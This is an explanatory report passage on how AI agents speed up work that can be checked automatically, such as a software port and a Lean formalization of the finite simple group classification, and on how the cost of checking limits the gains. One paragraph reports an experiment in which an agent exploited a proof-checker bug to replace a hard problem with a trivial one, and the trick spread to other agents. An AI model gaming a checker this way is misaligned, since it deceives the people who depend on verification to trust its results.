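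Much of the success came from how easy the new version was to check. The old program already defined the right behaviour, and Bun's developers had written its tests in a third language, so the same tests, with more than a million individual checks, worked on the new version. At ten seconds a line, one person would have needed about 70 weeks of full-time work just to read the million new lines. Even so, 19 known faults got through, and the team has since fixed them all. One occurred because Rust removes certain checks from finished programs, including one that contained code the program needed. A new product has no old version to copy and no ready-made tests, so it would benefit less from the same method.

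### Checking a 15,000-page proof

Computer-checked proof in mathematics is an even stricter test. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents produced such a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and reversed, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

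The agents wrote 43.1 million lines in 24 days in Lean, a language whose core program, the kernel, checks every logical step. At ten seconds a line, a person would need 60 working years to read them. Nobody has to read them all, as long as people check that the definitions and the final statement mean what mathematicians intend.

People supplied the proof itself and a good deal of organization. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 human contributors in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* and show the blueprint they gave the agents. The blueprint divided the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks, according to the Chinese news report *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (虎嗅网, 2026).

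虎嗅网 reports that, besides translating the published proof, the system found 34 major logical discrepancies in it. The most serious was in a 1986 argument by John Walter, where a crucial claim was false. The project worked with the mathematicians Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon to fill the gap with a new theorem, which builds on a theory Solomon published in 1976.

*AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) describes a smaller project on the same classification, in which a system from a team led by Tsinghua University proved four of the theorems in Lean between January and August. Running independent tasks in parallel made the system 4.2 times faster. Its network had 30,298 mathematical statements, and the longest chain of statements that each depended on the previous one had 458. If every statement took equally long and had to wait for those it depended on, unlimited agents could have worked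 at most 66 times faster than one. Agents can sometimes avoid waiting by assuming a result that others are still proving, but someone has to state that result correctly first.

Automatic checking is unreliable when the checker has flaws. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues (2026) in which agents proved mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. When the problems got hard, one agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents pointed out the cheating, tried to alert the organizers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no way to stop the others from cheating. A group of agents that works faster has more chances to find such a flaw.

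### When checking takes longer

Much other work has no fast, automatic check like the ones for Bun and the classification. Cheap copies make it easy to attempt many tasks at once, but whether this saves time depends on how long it takes to find out which attempts worked. If a person always checks the result and redoes any failure from the start, the average human time per task is

human time = time to check + (1 − success rate) × time to do the task by hand

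For a task that takes three hours by hand, this gives:

| Success rate | Checking takes 6 minutes | Checking takes 30 minutes | Checking takes 90 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.4 hours | 2.8 hours | 3.8 hours |
| 50% | 1.6 hours | 2.0 hours | 3.0 hours |
| 75% | 0.9 hours | 1.3 hours | 2.3 hours |

On tasks that take a person three hours, an agent that succeeds half the time saves an average of nearly an hour and a half per task if checking its work takes 6 minutes, but nothing if checking takes 90 minutes. If checking takes 90 minutes and the agent succeeds only a quarter of the time, using it wastes an average of 45 minutes per task.

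In laboratory science, checking an idea often requires a slow experiment. Genewein and colleagues point out that an AI might propose new biological mechanisms at digital speed, but confirming them takes as long as the chemical reactions and other physical processes involved. Simulations can replace only some of these experiments. A new organism, for example, is too complex to simulate precisely over long periods. If AI speeds up the proposing of hypotheses but not the testing, untested hypotheses will pile up.

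A laboratory can partly overcome this bottleneck by choosing its experiments better. Suppose it can test 40 hypotheses a year and one in twenty is right, so it makes two discoveries a year. If AI only doubled the number of hypotheses, the laboratory would still make two discoveries and have a longer backlog. If AI could also select 40 hypotheses with a one in five chance of being right, the laboratory would make about eight discoveries with the same equipment and staff.
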